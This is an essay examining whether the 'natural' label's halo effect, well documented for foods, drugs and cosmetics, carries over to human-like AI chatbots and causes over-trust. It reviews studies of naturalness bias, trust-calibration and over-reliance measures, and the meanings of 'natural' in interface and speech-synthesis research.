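# The naturalness heuristic and over-trust in human-like AI

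## The question, and how over-trust is measured

The naturalness heuristic is the mental shortcut "it is natural, so it is safe or good". Shoppers use it when they choose food, medicines and cosmetics, often with no other information about the product. AI companies now advertise chatbots as natural too, meaning that they are easy to talk to or talk much like a person. The shortcut may carry over to these chatbots, leading people to trust them more than their answers deserve, partly because they feel natural.

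A shopper choosing between two remedies might pick the herbal one, kava, because its bottle is labelled "natural". *10 Things To Know About the Science of Health*, a fact sheet from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), warns that the word has no official definition in medicine and does not always mean "safe". NCCIH lists kava and comfrey as herbs that can seriously harm the liver. Companies do not have to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a supplement is safe or effective before it is sold. The belief that natural products are better is common, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Is "Natural" Better?*, which adds that both natural and synthetic products can help and can have side effects. The shopper may have chosen the better remedy, but the label is not evidence either way.

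Suppose someone asks ChatGPT's voice mode whether two medicines are safe to take together, hears a relaxed and friendly answer, and acts on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) advertised the voice models behind that mode as built for "natural human-AI interaction", and listed "more natural conversations" next to "smarter answers". The models can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still speaking. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, they hand it to a separate model and read back the result, so the model with the pleasant manner does not work out the answers to harder questions. OpenAI also tested conversation and answers separately, using human ratings of how natural the conversation felt and benchmarks for the quality of the answers. The company did not claim that a natural conversation makes an answer more reliable, but a listener could easily assume that it does.

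### Shortcuts, design and what users read into it

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets people judge quickly without working through the evidence. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how this happens when people use an interface. The interface contains many cues, such as an accuracy figure, an auditor's certificate or a polished look. Users with enough time, knowledge and motivation may examine what a cue is worth, while others rely on a rule of thumb that the cue triggers.

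Liao and Sundar do not treat this as a defect, since nobody can check everything. They object to heuristics they call unfounded, which have little evidence behind them or are unlikely to hold. The look of a page, unlike an auditor's certificate, usually has no connection with how well a system works. A natural-sounding voice may or may not be a sign of a better system. GPT‑Live beat OpenAI's previous voice model on both naturalness and expert-level science questions, so a user who assumed that the more natural-sounding model was smarter would have been right about that pair, but only by luck.

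Human-like design means features that make a system resemble a person, such as a name, a voice, warmth or an informal tone. Anthropomorphism is something the user does. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines it as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between how developers build or present a system and how people interpret it.

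Human-like design and anthropomorphism often go together, though neither guarantees the other. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, expect human-like features to increase anthropomorphism in most cases. But they note that too many such features on an obviously non-human system can seem fake, and that people also anthropomorphise machines with hardly any of them. Giving a chatbot a first name changes its design, but the experimenter still has to ask participants whether they saw it as more human.

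### Trust, calibration and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and proposed treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so isn't worth the effort.

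Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's reliability. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. Lee and See also describe the opposite error, too little trust, in paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

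*CRiDiT* (2026), a proposal for tracking trust while people use an AI system, expresses the definition as a formula. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, *M*, from an estimate of the person's trust, *H*, to get the gap Δ = *H* − *M*. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is above a threshold τ, under-trusts it if Δ is below −τ, and is well calibrated if Δ is in between. A lower threshold suits riskier uses. If *H* is 0.9 and *M* is 0.8, the person over-trusts the system when τ is 0.05 but not when τ is 0.15.

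The formula requires trust and capability to be measured on the same scale, but many studies measure only trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much of the research uses a general trust questionnaire, whereas calibration is a relation between trust and capability. If a friendlier chatbot raises the average rating from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, users may now over-trust it, or they may have trusted it too little before.

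Over-reliance, the behavioural sign of over-trust, is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is an action, regardless of what the user feels. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right.

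Trust ratings are a poor substitute for counting these actions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on that advice appropriately. A person can rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no alternative.

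The simplest behavioural measure is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's, but a match doesn't prove that the AI influenced the user, who may already have held the same wrong belief. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used, at least in part, a two-step procedure in which participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Calibration and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure them in largely the same way, by counting how many times users follow the AI's advice.

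### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. An assistant comes in a plain version and a human-like version. Both give the same answers to 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are correct. When a user rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time.

| | Plain version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
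| Rejects right answers (of 80) | 10 | 4 |
| Accepts wrong answers (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Rejects wrong answers (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Solves alone, after rejecting | 11 of 22 | 5 of 10 |
| Final score | 81 | 81 |

Over-reliance rises from 40% of wrong answers (8 of 20) to 70% (14 of 20). Under-reliance falls from 12.5% of right answers to 5%, and the final score stays the same.

This is because the user accepts 12 more answers with the human-like version, six right and six wrong, and would also have got six right by answering those 12 questions alone. The outcome therefore depends on how well the user does without help. A user who can solve three-quarters of the questions where they reject the AI's answer scores 86.5 with the plain version and 83.5 with the human-like one. If they can solve only a quarter, the human-like version raises their score from 75.5 to 78.5, even though over-reliance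 rises by the same amount.

Higher trust, over-reliance and harm are separate findings, and a study that establishes one has not established the others. A questionnaire might show that the user likes and trusts the human-like version more, but not that half of the extra acceptances were mistakes. Counting the accepted errors shows that, but not whether the user is worse off. The final score does not fully measure harm either, because some errors are worse than others. Both versions leave 19 errors, of which the assistant supplies eight in the plain version and 14 in the human-like one. If the assistant's errors are more serious than the user's own, such as a confident mistake about a drug interaction compared with an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, the human-like version does more harm at the same score.

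Average calibration can also mislead. The user of the plain version accepts 78 answers in 100 from an assistant that is right 80 times in 100. If acceptance is a proxy for trust, this user is almost perfectly calibrated, yet still accepts two of every five wrong answers. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and this user's trust has low resolution.

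Real conversations are harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot can give a partly right answer, that its influence builds up over many turns, and that a question about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer. For such uses, they propose looking at what happens to the user afterwards, if necessary days or weeks later. The counts in the table still work for questions of fact, where a researcher can plant known errors.

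### The argument in four premises

The claim that the naturalness heuristic produces over-trust in AI needs all of the following to be true.

1. The label "natural" raises people's judgments of a product's safety or quality without evidence about the product.
2. Users class human-like or easy-to-use AI as natural in the same sense, or else the word's good associations carry over to it.
3. This raises their trust in the AI.
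4. The added trust exceeds the AI's reliability and changes which answers they accept.

Consumer research bears on the first premise. The useful experiments keep the product identical, or as close to it as possible, and change only the label or stated origin. Surveys in which people say they like natural products are weaker evidence, because respondents may be thinking of real differences between products.

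The premise about how users class AI is what makes this an argument about naturalness. It has two versions, which predict different things. If users put a chatbot in the same category as a herbal remedy, they should be less inclined to call it artificial. If only the associations of the word "natural" carry over, users can know they are talking to software and still warm to it because the word is pleasant. Studies of what people mean by "natural", and of whether they regard AI as artificial, can help decide between the two versions. A more direct test would be to advertise the same chatbot with and without the word.

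If this premise is false but the next two are true, people would still over-trust human-like chatbots, but for some other reason. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest several, including fluent language, social cues and ease of use. The reason matters in practice because a rule against the word "natural" in advertisements would do little about any of these.

To test whether human-like design raises trust, researchers vary how a system looks, talks or is presented and keep its competence the same. In a typical experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a chatbot had either a computer image or a photograph of a person, was called either "bot#156" or "David", and wrote in either a machine-like or a human-like style. Combining these features gave eight versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the name from that of the writing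 style. Such an experiment can show that human-like design raises trust, but to test whether naturalness is the reason, researchers would also need to ask participants how natural the chatbot seemed. Even then, a correlation between ratings of naturalness and trust would not rule out other explanations.

Testing the last premise requires wrong answers and a record of who accepts them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!" The researchers recorded whether each final answer was correct and whether it matched the chatbot's, and used a separate questionnaire to measure trust in chatbots in general. Participants saw the chatbot's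 answer from the outset, so a match could reflect what they already believed, but random assignment should spread such beliefs evenly across the two styles. The artificial error rate of one half gives the researchers enough mistakes to count, but it also means that this chatbot deserves much less trust than the one in the worked example.

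## What the "natural" label does to judgments of food, medicines and cosmetics

Naturalness bias is the tendency to prefer something labelled natural over an equivalent labelled synthetic or man-made. The naturalness heuristic is the inference from "natural" to "safe or good". This inference may cause the preference, but someone can have the preference without making the inference, just as a person can prefer a handmade mug while knowing that it holds coffee no better than a factory one. The first premise of the argument about AI concerns the inference, but most experiments measure the preference.

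*Naturally better?* (Meier, Dillard and Lappas, 2019) reviewed studies of foods, medicine, beauty products, cigarettes and lighting, and found that people favoured the natural item even when it was identical to the alternative or no better. *The Naturalness Bias Influences Drug and Vaccine Decisions across Cultures* (Ji, Lappas and colleagues, 2023) found the bias in both China and North America, in three studies with 1,927 participants.

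### Two kinds of reason

In 2004 the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues asked undergraduates and a representative sample of American adults about natural foods and medicines and their artificial counterparts. Most preferred the natural versions, and the preference was stronger for foods than for medicines. When the researchers told participants that the two versions were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective, the great majority of those who had preferred natural still did. A majority of this group still preferred natural even when told that the two were chemically identical. *An Aversion to Intervention* (Cheng and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) describes one of the study's comparisons, in which participants strongly preferred a natural apple to a commercially grown one. Learning that the two apples tasted the same and had the same chemistry made no difference.

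Rozin and colleagues distinguished instrumental reasons for preferring natural products, such as being healthier, working better or tasting nicer, from ideational reasons, which are moral or aesthetic and treat natural as better in itself. A baker who avoids synthetic vanilla flavouring because they think it is bad for them has an instrumental reason, while one who knows it is harmless but still wants flavouring from a plant has an ideational one. Because the preference persisted when health and chemistry were equal, they concluded that a substantial part of it is ideational.

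This distinction matters for over-trust because only the first baker may be mistaken about the flavouring, and evidence could show it. The second trusts the synthetic version exactly as much as it deserves.

The conclusion that much of the preference is ideational assumes that participants believed what the researchers told them. *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* gives a reason to doubt that they did. In its first study, 104 lay people and 101 doctors from American medical schools read about two drugs. They read that researchers had studied each drug for 20 years, and that each worked in 85% of users and caused serious side effects in 0.5%. The drugs differed only in that one contained ingredients found in nature. The lay people rated the natural drug safer, by an average of 0.76 points on a nine-point scale. The doctors rated the two drugs equally safe. Some of what looks like an ideational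 preference may therefore be a belief about safety that the researchers failed to remove.

Other evidence for ideational reasons does not depend on participants accepting that two products are identical. Scott, Rozin and Small (2020), in *Consumers Prefer "Natural" More for Preventatives Than for Curatives*, asked 604 people to imagine choosing a cold remedy. In some scenarios their top priority was the most ethical product, and in others it was the treatment with the best risks and benefits for them. People preferred natural remedies more strongly when ethics came first. On a seven-point scale where 4 means indifference, their preference for a natural remedy to prevent a cold averaged 5.71 when ethics came first and 5.29 when risks and benefits did. For a remedy to cure a cold, the averages were 5.33 and 4.65.

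Using data from 41 countries along with surveys and experiments, Cheng and Mukhopadhyay found that people who believe strongly in the Protestant work ethic, a set of beliefs about hard work, frugality and self-reliance, are more likely to prefer natural healthcare. They attribute this to a general dislike of outside intervention, since natural remedies seem to involve less of it.

Some people also hold a general belief that nature is kind. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* developed a ten-item scale to measure this belief and found that people who had lived through a natural disaster held it no less than others. It compared different people, so it cannot show whether a disaster changes anyone's mind, but it suggests the belief is fairly resistant to experience.

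### Choosing between equal options

Much of the early research asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. Brian Meier, a psychologist at Gettysburg College, and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether people would act on a preference for natural products. *Perceived Naturalness Biases Objective Behavior in Both Trivial and Meaningful Contexts* reports the experiments, which Dolan (2024) describes in *People overwhelmingly choose "natural" products, from chocolate to drugs*.

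In the first, 174 students squeezed a device that measures grip strength. They could then try a "natural" or a "synthetic" performance drink before squeezing it again. Both drinks were water, and 84% of the students chose the natural one.

The second experiment seemed riskier. The researchers invited 52 students to test a blood-clotting drug through a finger prick. An assistant in a lab coat went through the procedure with gloves and alcohol wipes, but used no needle and gave no drug. Of the students who agreed to take part, 73% chose the natural version of the drug.

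In the third experiment, researchers offered 98 students chocolate made with natural or synthetic cocoa and warned them that the cocoa might upset their stomachs. Of those who volunteered, 84% chose natural. In the last experiment, they approached 200 people on and around a campus and let them keep a sticker supposedly printed with natural or synthetic ink. A natural sticker was the choice of 66%, and participants rated the natural stickers more appealing and higher in quality.

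Without any bias, about half would have chosen each option, so the word "natural" affected people's choices. But the percentages do not show how strong their preference was. When people must pick between two otherwise identical options, a slight preference for "natural" leads to the same choice as a strong one.

These choices don't demonstrate over-trust either, because a student may have expected equally little from both drinks and taken the natural one to break the tie. Similarly, the doctors in *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* rated the drugs equally safe, but 79.2% chose the natural one for themselves, close to the 87.5% of lay people who did.

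A second study in the same paper let participants express no preference, using a nine-point scale on which 5 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the natural option. Lay people averaged 6.91 and doctors 5.41. When the doctors were choosing for a patient, their average of 5.15 was statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Few of the doctors the researchers emailed took part (105 of 1,526 replied to the first study), so those who did may not be typical.

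An older survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists, which the paper cites, shows how much the results depend on whether respondents can say they have no preference. The survey described a natural and a man-made hormone therapy as identical, and 31% of the doctors preferred the natural one, 3% preferred the man-made one and 66% had no preference. If the survey had required a choice, 64% would have picked natural if the undecided had split evenly, and 97% if the undecided had all used the label as a tie-breaker.

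The safety ratings are therefore more useful than the choices for testing the first premise, because lay people rated the natural drug safer even though the information they were given contradicted this. The effect is fairly small, about three-quarters of a point out of nine. It is also specific to safety, since lay people did not rate the natural drug significantly more effective in either study.

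### When the natural option is worse

Most people stop choosing a natural drug when they are told it is less safe or less effective, but some still choose it. Meier and Lappas (2016), in *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity*, tested this in five studies with 1,223 participants. When the natural drug was as safe and effective as the alternative, about 79% chose it. That fell to about 20% when participants were told it was less safe, and to about the same figure when they were told it was less effective.

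Verasight's *2026 SBM Omnibus Survey* (2026) produced a much higher figure when it asked 1,000 American adults to choose between two drugs that each worked in 85% of users. The synthetic drug caused serious side effects in 0.5% of users and the natural drug in 1.0%. Even so, 58% of respondents preferred the natural drug, including 36% of all respondents who strongly preferred it. A quarter had no preference and 17% preferred the synthetic drug.

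The studies used different samples and answer options, so the rise from 20% to 58% is not a trend. The way the survey presented the drugs may explain some of the gap. The two descriptions were nearly identical, with "SYNTHETIC" and "NATURAL" in capitals and the side-effect rates in ordinary type. Some respondents probably missed the difference between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the survey had no later question to check whether they had seen it.

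Other respondents may have seen the difference but doubted the figures, or thought half a percentage point too small to matter. Respondents who saw the word "natural" and read no further were using the label in place of evidence, which is the plainest form of the naturalness heuristic. Those who noticed the extra risk and accepted it to get a natural drug did not necessarily trust that drug too much. Asking everyone which drug they thought was safer would have helped distinguish these groups.

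### Safer but less potent

Scott and colleagues predicted that people would prefer natural products more strongly for preventing a problem than for curing it. They proposed that people believe natural products to be safer but less potent. Safety matters more to people who are healthy and want to stay that way, while potency matters more to those who are already ill. If "natural" simply made everything about a product seem better, the preference should be about equally strong for both uses.

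In the first of their studies, 1,004 people answered questions about nine problems, including vitamin B12 deficiency, colds, household mould and leaking pipes. Half of the participants imagined preventing the problems and half imagined curing them. Both groups considered the same product for each problem. For example, participants imagined either that they were healthy and wanted to prevent a vitamin B12 deficiency or that they already had one, and then said whether they preferred vitamin B12 from soybean plants or from a laboratory. The preference for natural was stronger for prevention in all nine cases, but the average difference was small (*d* = 0.27, or about a quarter of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages).

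In another study, 800 people chose a product for colds from images of real packages, knowing that some participants would receive the product they chose. Half of the 50 products carried a natural claim. Of those looking for something to prevent a cold, 73% chose a natural product, compared with 55% of those who wanted to treat one. This task was closer to real shopping than the imaginary scenarios, but the two groups saw different products, so the natural products for preventing colds may simply have looked better than those for treating them.

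Scott and colleagues also found the pattern in an American health survey. Among 9,972 people who had used alternative therapies in the past year, 65.3% of those using their main therapy for wellness or prevention gave its naturalness as a reason, compared with 39.8% of those using it for something else.

#### Reversing the beliefs

The researchers tested whether beliefs about safety and potency produce this pattern by changing those beliefs. They asked 1,505 people to choose between a natural and a synthetic drug for an infectious disease. One group read that the natural drug was stronger but had more side effects, a second read that it was weaker but had fewer, and a third read nothing about strength or side effects.

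| What participants read about the natural drug | Average when preventing | Average when curing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about strength or risk | 5.27 | 4.89 |
| Weaker, with less risk | 5.58 | 4.48 |
| Stronger, with more risk | 3.39 | 3.85 |

On this scale, 4 means indifference and higher numbers mean a preference for the natural drug. People usually prefer a natural drug more for preventing a disease than for curing it, but this pattern reversed when the natural drug was the stronger and riskier of the two. Those who wanted to prevent the disease then favoured the synthetic drug.

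The last two rows give a rough estimate of how much the word "natural" still affected preferences once people knew the drugs' strengths and risks. If the word had no effect, swapping the descriptions would flip the preference around 4, the point of indifference, and the two figures in each column would average 4. They average about 4.5 for preventing and 4.2 for curing, so the word still shifted preferences toward the natural drug by about 0.5 and 0.2 points. With no information about strength or risk, preferences were 1.3 and 0.9 points on the natural side of indifference, so most of the advantage disappeared once people had that information.

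People may have used the label to guess at safety and stopped guessing when they had the facts, or they may have used it as a tie-breaker, which counts for less when there is no tie. The participants' ratings somewhat support the second explanation. Those given no information about the drugs rated the natural one only slightly less risky than the synthetic one, at 3.88 on a scale where 4 meant equal. They rated the two as equally potent, which Scott and colleagues had not expected. The difference in perceived risk seems too small to explain a preference of more than a point.

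The other experiments do show that safety and potency both matter. In one, participants read scores out of 100, attributed to the US Food and Drug Administration, that rated the natural drug 10 for potency and the synthetic one 90. When the natural drug was also much safer, the gap between preventing and curing was roughly three times as large as when it was only a little safer. A matching experiment on potency gave a similar result. But because participants in experiments like these are told that natural drugs are less potent, the results cannot show that people already believe it. The evidence that people assume natural products are safer is better than the evidence that they assume natural products are weaker.

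When the natural drug scored only 10 points higher on safety than the synthetic one (90 versus 80), people choosing a preventive drug were still indifferent on average (4.02), despite the huge difference in potency. Opinions varied widely, and every version used the words "natural" and "synthetic", so the result may partly reflect people who care a great deal about safety. But the label probably had some effect.

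Scott and colleagues allow that the belief in the safety of natural products may be right in some cases, but suspect that it is sometimes wrong in the United States, where supplements are lightly regulated. They cite an official estimate that supplements cause 50,000 adverse health events a year, and note that plants themselves make 99.99% of the pesticides in the human diet, as a defence against being eaten. These figures show that natural things can be dangerous, but they don't compare the risk of a natural product with that of a synthetic equivalent.

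### Labels on food and cosmetics

The word "natural" on a food label can provide some information about the food. *The misuse of "natural" claims on food products* used an index of naturalness to score 121 foods sold in Switzerland with a "natural" claim. Most of them had higher average scores than foods without the claim, though some scored poorly. In a separate experiment, 373 Swiss consumers generally judged products with the claim to be more natural and healthier. A shopper who concludes from the label that a food is more natural will therefore often be right, but the label provides no evidence that the food is healthier.

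In cosmetics, *Natural ingredients claim's halo effect on hedonic sensory experiences of perfumes* asked 112 people to test three scents, all made entirely from natural essential oils. Only half were told beforehand that the ingredients were natural. The paper reports that this claim affected how pleasant people found the scents, through a halo effect, in which one good quality makes a thing's other qualities seem better. Everyone smelled the same perfumes, so the perfumes themselves cannot explain the difference. Participants also had no synthetic perfume for comparison, so the claim did more than help them choose between otherwise equal products. But the experiment measured pleasure, and someone who enjoys a perfume more has not necessarily misjudged its safety.

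Many consumers do choose natural cosmetics for safety, however, to keep chemicals off their skin, as Koncz, Nemeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Potential side effects of toxic and restricted substances found in cosmetics*. The researchers examined reports from 2005 to 2023 on cosmetics declared to be of natural origin in Safety Gate, the European Union's alert system for dangerous products. Of the products in these reports, 64% contained unauthorised substances, 14% exceeded the legal limit for a permitted one, and another 12% had microbial contamination. The most common problem ingredient was lilial, a fragrance chemical.

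These percentages describe products already flagged as safety concerns, so they do not show how many natural cosmetics are unsafe or whether conventional ones are any safer. They are still evidence that a buyer who treats the label as a guarantee can be badly wrong, sometimes because the product contains the kind of substance the buyer was trying to avoid.

### Who has the bias, and what reduces it

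People differ in how much they care about naturalness, and the same person may care more about it in food than in detergent. *Development of a Naturalness Preference Scale* (Bayerman, Li and colleagues) presents a 20-item questionnaire that measures these differences. It has separate sections for medicine, food and household products because the answers fell into three related groups. Scores were reasonably stable when people took it again. The final version leaves out items where agreeing would lower the score, so people who tend to agree with any statement may score too high.

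People who scored higher on the medicine section tended to be less willing to take a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine (*r* = −0.45) and to believe more in unproven natural remedies for the disease (*r* = 0.29). The first correlation corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in willingness to be vaccinated. *I trust my immunity more than your vaccines* also found that a bias towards nature strongly predicted questionable health behaviour during the pandemic.

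*The naturalness bias* (Meier, Dillard and Lappas, 2026) concludes that beliefs about safety are one cause of the bias and suggests that scepticism about science may be another. The role of scepticism is still a hypothesis. Someone who distrusts drug companies may turn to herbs, or a love of natural things may come first and make laboratory products seem suspect.

If scepticism about science contributes to the bias, the people most drawn to natural products could also be the most wary of a machine built by a technology company. This would complicate the argument about AI, because a chatbot advertised as natural might appeal least to the people who usually respond most to the word. Researchers could test this by giving chatbot users the Naturalness Preference Scale, but they would need to add items about technology, which it does not cover.

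Explaining the bias to people seems to weaken it. *A Behavioral Confirmation and Reduction of the Natural versus Synthetic Drug Bias* (Meier, Dillard and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which some participants learned about the bias and were told that neither natural nor synthetic substances are inherently good or bad. These participants showed less preference for the natural drug, and changes in how safe and effective they thought the drugs were helped explain why. If people preferred natural drugs purely because they valued naturalness for its own sake, correcting their beliefs about safety should have made little difference. But people who have just heard about a bias may try not to show it.

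People can treat a drug's natural origin as a sign of safety and still want scientific evidence. In *Anything that helps*, a set of interviews about psychedelic-assisted therapy, cancer patients and their carers saw naturally occurring psychedelics as "less risky", but also wanted products that had been through rigorous scientific testing.

### How far the first premise holds

The first premise holds in a limited form. Lay people judge a drug safer because it is natural, even when they are shown figures to the contrary, and similar labels improve their opinion of foods, perfumes and even stickers. But the effect on judgment is much smaller than one would expect when 80% or more of people choose the natural option. In the drug studies, people also did not reliably judge the natural product more effective, and an AI system's accuracy is arguably closer to a drug's effectiveness than to its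 safety.

Most of the experiments also put a natural product next to a synthetic one, which draws attention to the difference. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people judge a product on its own. Someone talking to a chatbot usually has no "synthetic" version to compare it with, so the perfume experiment may be a better guide to their judgments than the drug studies.

The evidence is also limited by the kinds of products studied. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise*, a study of buildings whose design imitates living things, notes that research on the bias has mainly concerned products applied directly to the body, such as food, drugs and cosmetics. It cautions that a preference for natural products does not necessarily extend to technology modelled on nature. The same caution applies to chatbots that imitate human conversation, since they are more like these buildings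 than like herbal remedies.

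## What "natural" means when it is said of an interface

A herbal remedy is called natural because of its origin: it comes from nature with little human intervention. When a voice assistant is called natural, the word can mean that people find it easy or familiar to use, or that it is human-like and talks much as a person would. Most consumer research on naturalness is about origin. Its findings apply to chatbots only if people associate natural origin with ease of use or human-likeness.

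### Natural in origin

People mostly define natural food by what nobody has done to it. Scott and Rozin (2017) note in *Are additives unnatural?* that when researchers asked Americans and Europeans to define "natural", the most common answers were "no processing" and "no additives".

For *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Rozin asked American students and adults from Philadelphia's jury pool to rate how natural various things were before and after changes such as freezing, mixing, domestication and genetic engineering. Chemical changes reduced naturalness much more than physical ones, and how a thing had been processed mattered more than what it contained. By that rule, spring water becomes less natural if someone takes out the minerals and puts them back, even though its contents are the same.

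Scott and Rozin measured naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100. They told participants that a tree on an unclimbed mountain peak should score near 100, a plastic toy pistol near 0, and a boiled egg somewhere in between. In their first experiment, 152 students gave organic milk an average of 91 and conventionally produced milk 48. The students also rated organic milk and orange juice with an ingredient added, such as sugar or pulp, or with the same ingredient removed. Removing the ingredient lowered the rating by about 29 points and adding it by about 33, so the difference between the two was small compared with the effect of changing the product at all.

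Another of their experiments separated the effect of processing from that of content. Drinks with 15% more of an ingredient averaged 58 if the producer added it all at once, and 54 if it was added in 5% steps over three days. The final contents were identical, so only the extra handling can explain the lower score. But the first 5% had already lowered the score by 21 points, so most of the loss comes with the first intervention.

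Developers make a chatbot by collecting text, adjusting billions of numbers until a model predicts that text well, and then training the model further to answer in the style they want. Scott and Rozin did not ask about software, but their participants rated milk 30 points lower when it had an extra ingredient, so they would presumably rate a chatbot close to the plastic pistol.

### Natural to use

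By 2010, computer companies were calling touchscreens, speech recognition and gesture control "natural user interfaces". Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, predicted that people would remember that year as the one when "more natural forms of interaction" arrived alongside the mouse and keyboard. The design researcher Don Norman quoted this prediction at the start of *Natural User Interfaces Are Not Natural*, a 2010 column in the magazine *Interactions*, and called "natural" a marketing name.

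Norman expected gestures to be useful, but thought that people would have to learn them like any other way to operate a computer. Few gestures are innate, and even a shake of the head puzzles Westerners in India. Menus let users see what a system can do. A gesture leaves no trace, so a user who gets no response has little evidence of why. Norman added that the mouse and keyboard are not natural either.

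The column also describes a gesture that was too natural. To bowl on Nintendo's Wii console, players swung an arm and released a switch on the controller when they would have let go of a ball. Some let go of the controller instead, which occasionally broke the television. They were doing what works with a real ball, which requires no belief about nature. People who talk to a chatbot as they would to a person might likewise believe it as they would a person, out of habit. Their trust would be misplaced, but the naturalness heuristic would not have caused it.

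O'Hara, Harper and colleagues took up Norman's criticism in *On the naturalness of touchless* (2013). They argued that researchers used "natural" so routinely that the assumptions behind the word, and their effect on design, needed examining. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein for the idea that people create shared meanings through what they do. On this view, whether waving at a screen feels natural depends on who is waving, where, and who else is there, as well as on the sensor.

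Hansen and Dalsgaard made the most direct attack on the word in *Note to Self* (2015). They counted 19 publications that mentioned natural user interfaces in one large computing archive in 2007, and 85 in 2014, few of which tried to clarify the term. They pointed out that these interfaces are entirely man-made, so the word can only refer to the experience of using them. Even then, its meaning was unclear. They found three separate ideas in Wikipedia's definition: users do not notice the interface, they do not have to learn it, and they can easily become experts. Many products sold as natural did not fit this definition. For example, the speech recognition of the time worked best for people who spoke in a flat, robotic voice, preferably without an accent.

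Hansen and Dalsgaard objected mainly that the word "natural" gives an unfamiliar product good associations without committing anyone to a claim about whether or how it works. "Who wants something unnatural if you can get the natural?" they asked. They argued from theories of language and advertising and did not run an experiment, so they give a reason to expect the word to influence users but don't measure how much it does.

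Some designers have since dropped the word "natural". *Talking Spell* (2025), which presents a wearable device for talking to everyday objects, cites this debate and judges the device on usability, effectiveness and intuitiveness rather than naturalness.

Language models have made flat, robotic speech unnecessary, but *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) suggests that people who program by describing what they want in ordinary language may still have to find out which descriptions get good results. One participant described this as learning to play by the model's rules.

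### Human-like

In research on synthetic speech, "natural" usually means human-like, as *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (2026) observes. *Exploring Prosodic Features Modelling for Secondary Emotions Needed for Empathetic Speech Synthesis* asked listeners to rate the naturalness of a voice intended for healthcare robots and told them this meant "how close this voice is to the human voice". A prompt in *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), which tests automated judges of synthetic speech, defines completely natural speech as indistinguishable from a human's.

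Ordinary users also use "natural" this way. In *AI-Facilitated Episodic Future Thinking For Adults with Obesity* (2025), a participant praised a chatbot for using everyday words and not sounding like a machine, and concluded, "to me, it sounded natural".

Other speech researchers think this definition is incomplete. In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) say that naturalness includes appropriateness, or how well a voice suits its use, as well as human-likeness. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) question human speech as the standard of comparison. Listeners usually compare a synthetic voice with a recording, but a recording can't respond to anyone, and playing one back is itself a kind of speech synthesis. A robot may also need a voice that no human could produce. In *Task and Situation-Aware Evaluation of Speech and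 Speech Synthesis*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Edlund, Le Maguer and colleagues would rather ask whether speech is good than how human it is.

Foreign accents show how ratings of naturalness can mislead. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners took the accent into account when they rated how natural a synthetic voice was, but less so when they rated how human-like it was. Millions of real people have foreign accents, so the naturalness ratings apparently reflected more than whether the voice could be human. Listeners may also have been judging whether it matched what they expected to hear.

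The same problem could affect studies of chatbots. If researchers ask "How natural was it?", some participants may report how human the chatbot seemed, and others how familiar or suitable its manner was. A correlation between those answers and trust would be hard to interpret. Separate questions about ease of use, human-likeness and origin would avoid this.

### Four awkward cases

| | Natural in origin | Natural to use | Human-like |
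|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's "natural" scrolling | No | After some practice | No |
| A command line, for an expert | No | Yes | No |
| A lifelike synthetic voice | No | Usually | Yes |
| A chatbot described as brain-inspired | No | Unclear | Unclear |

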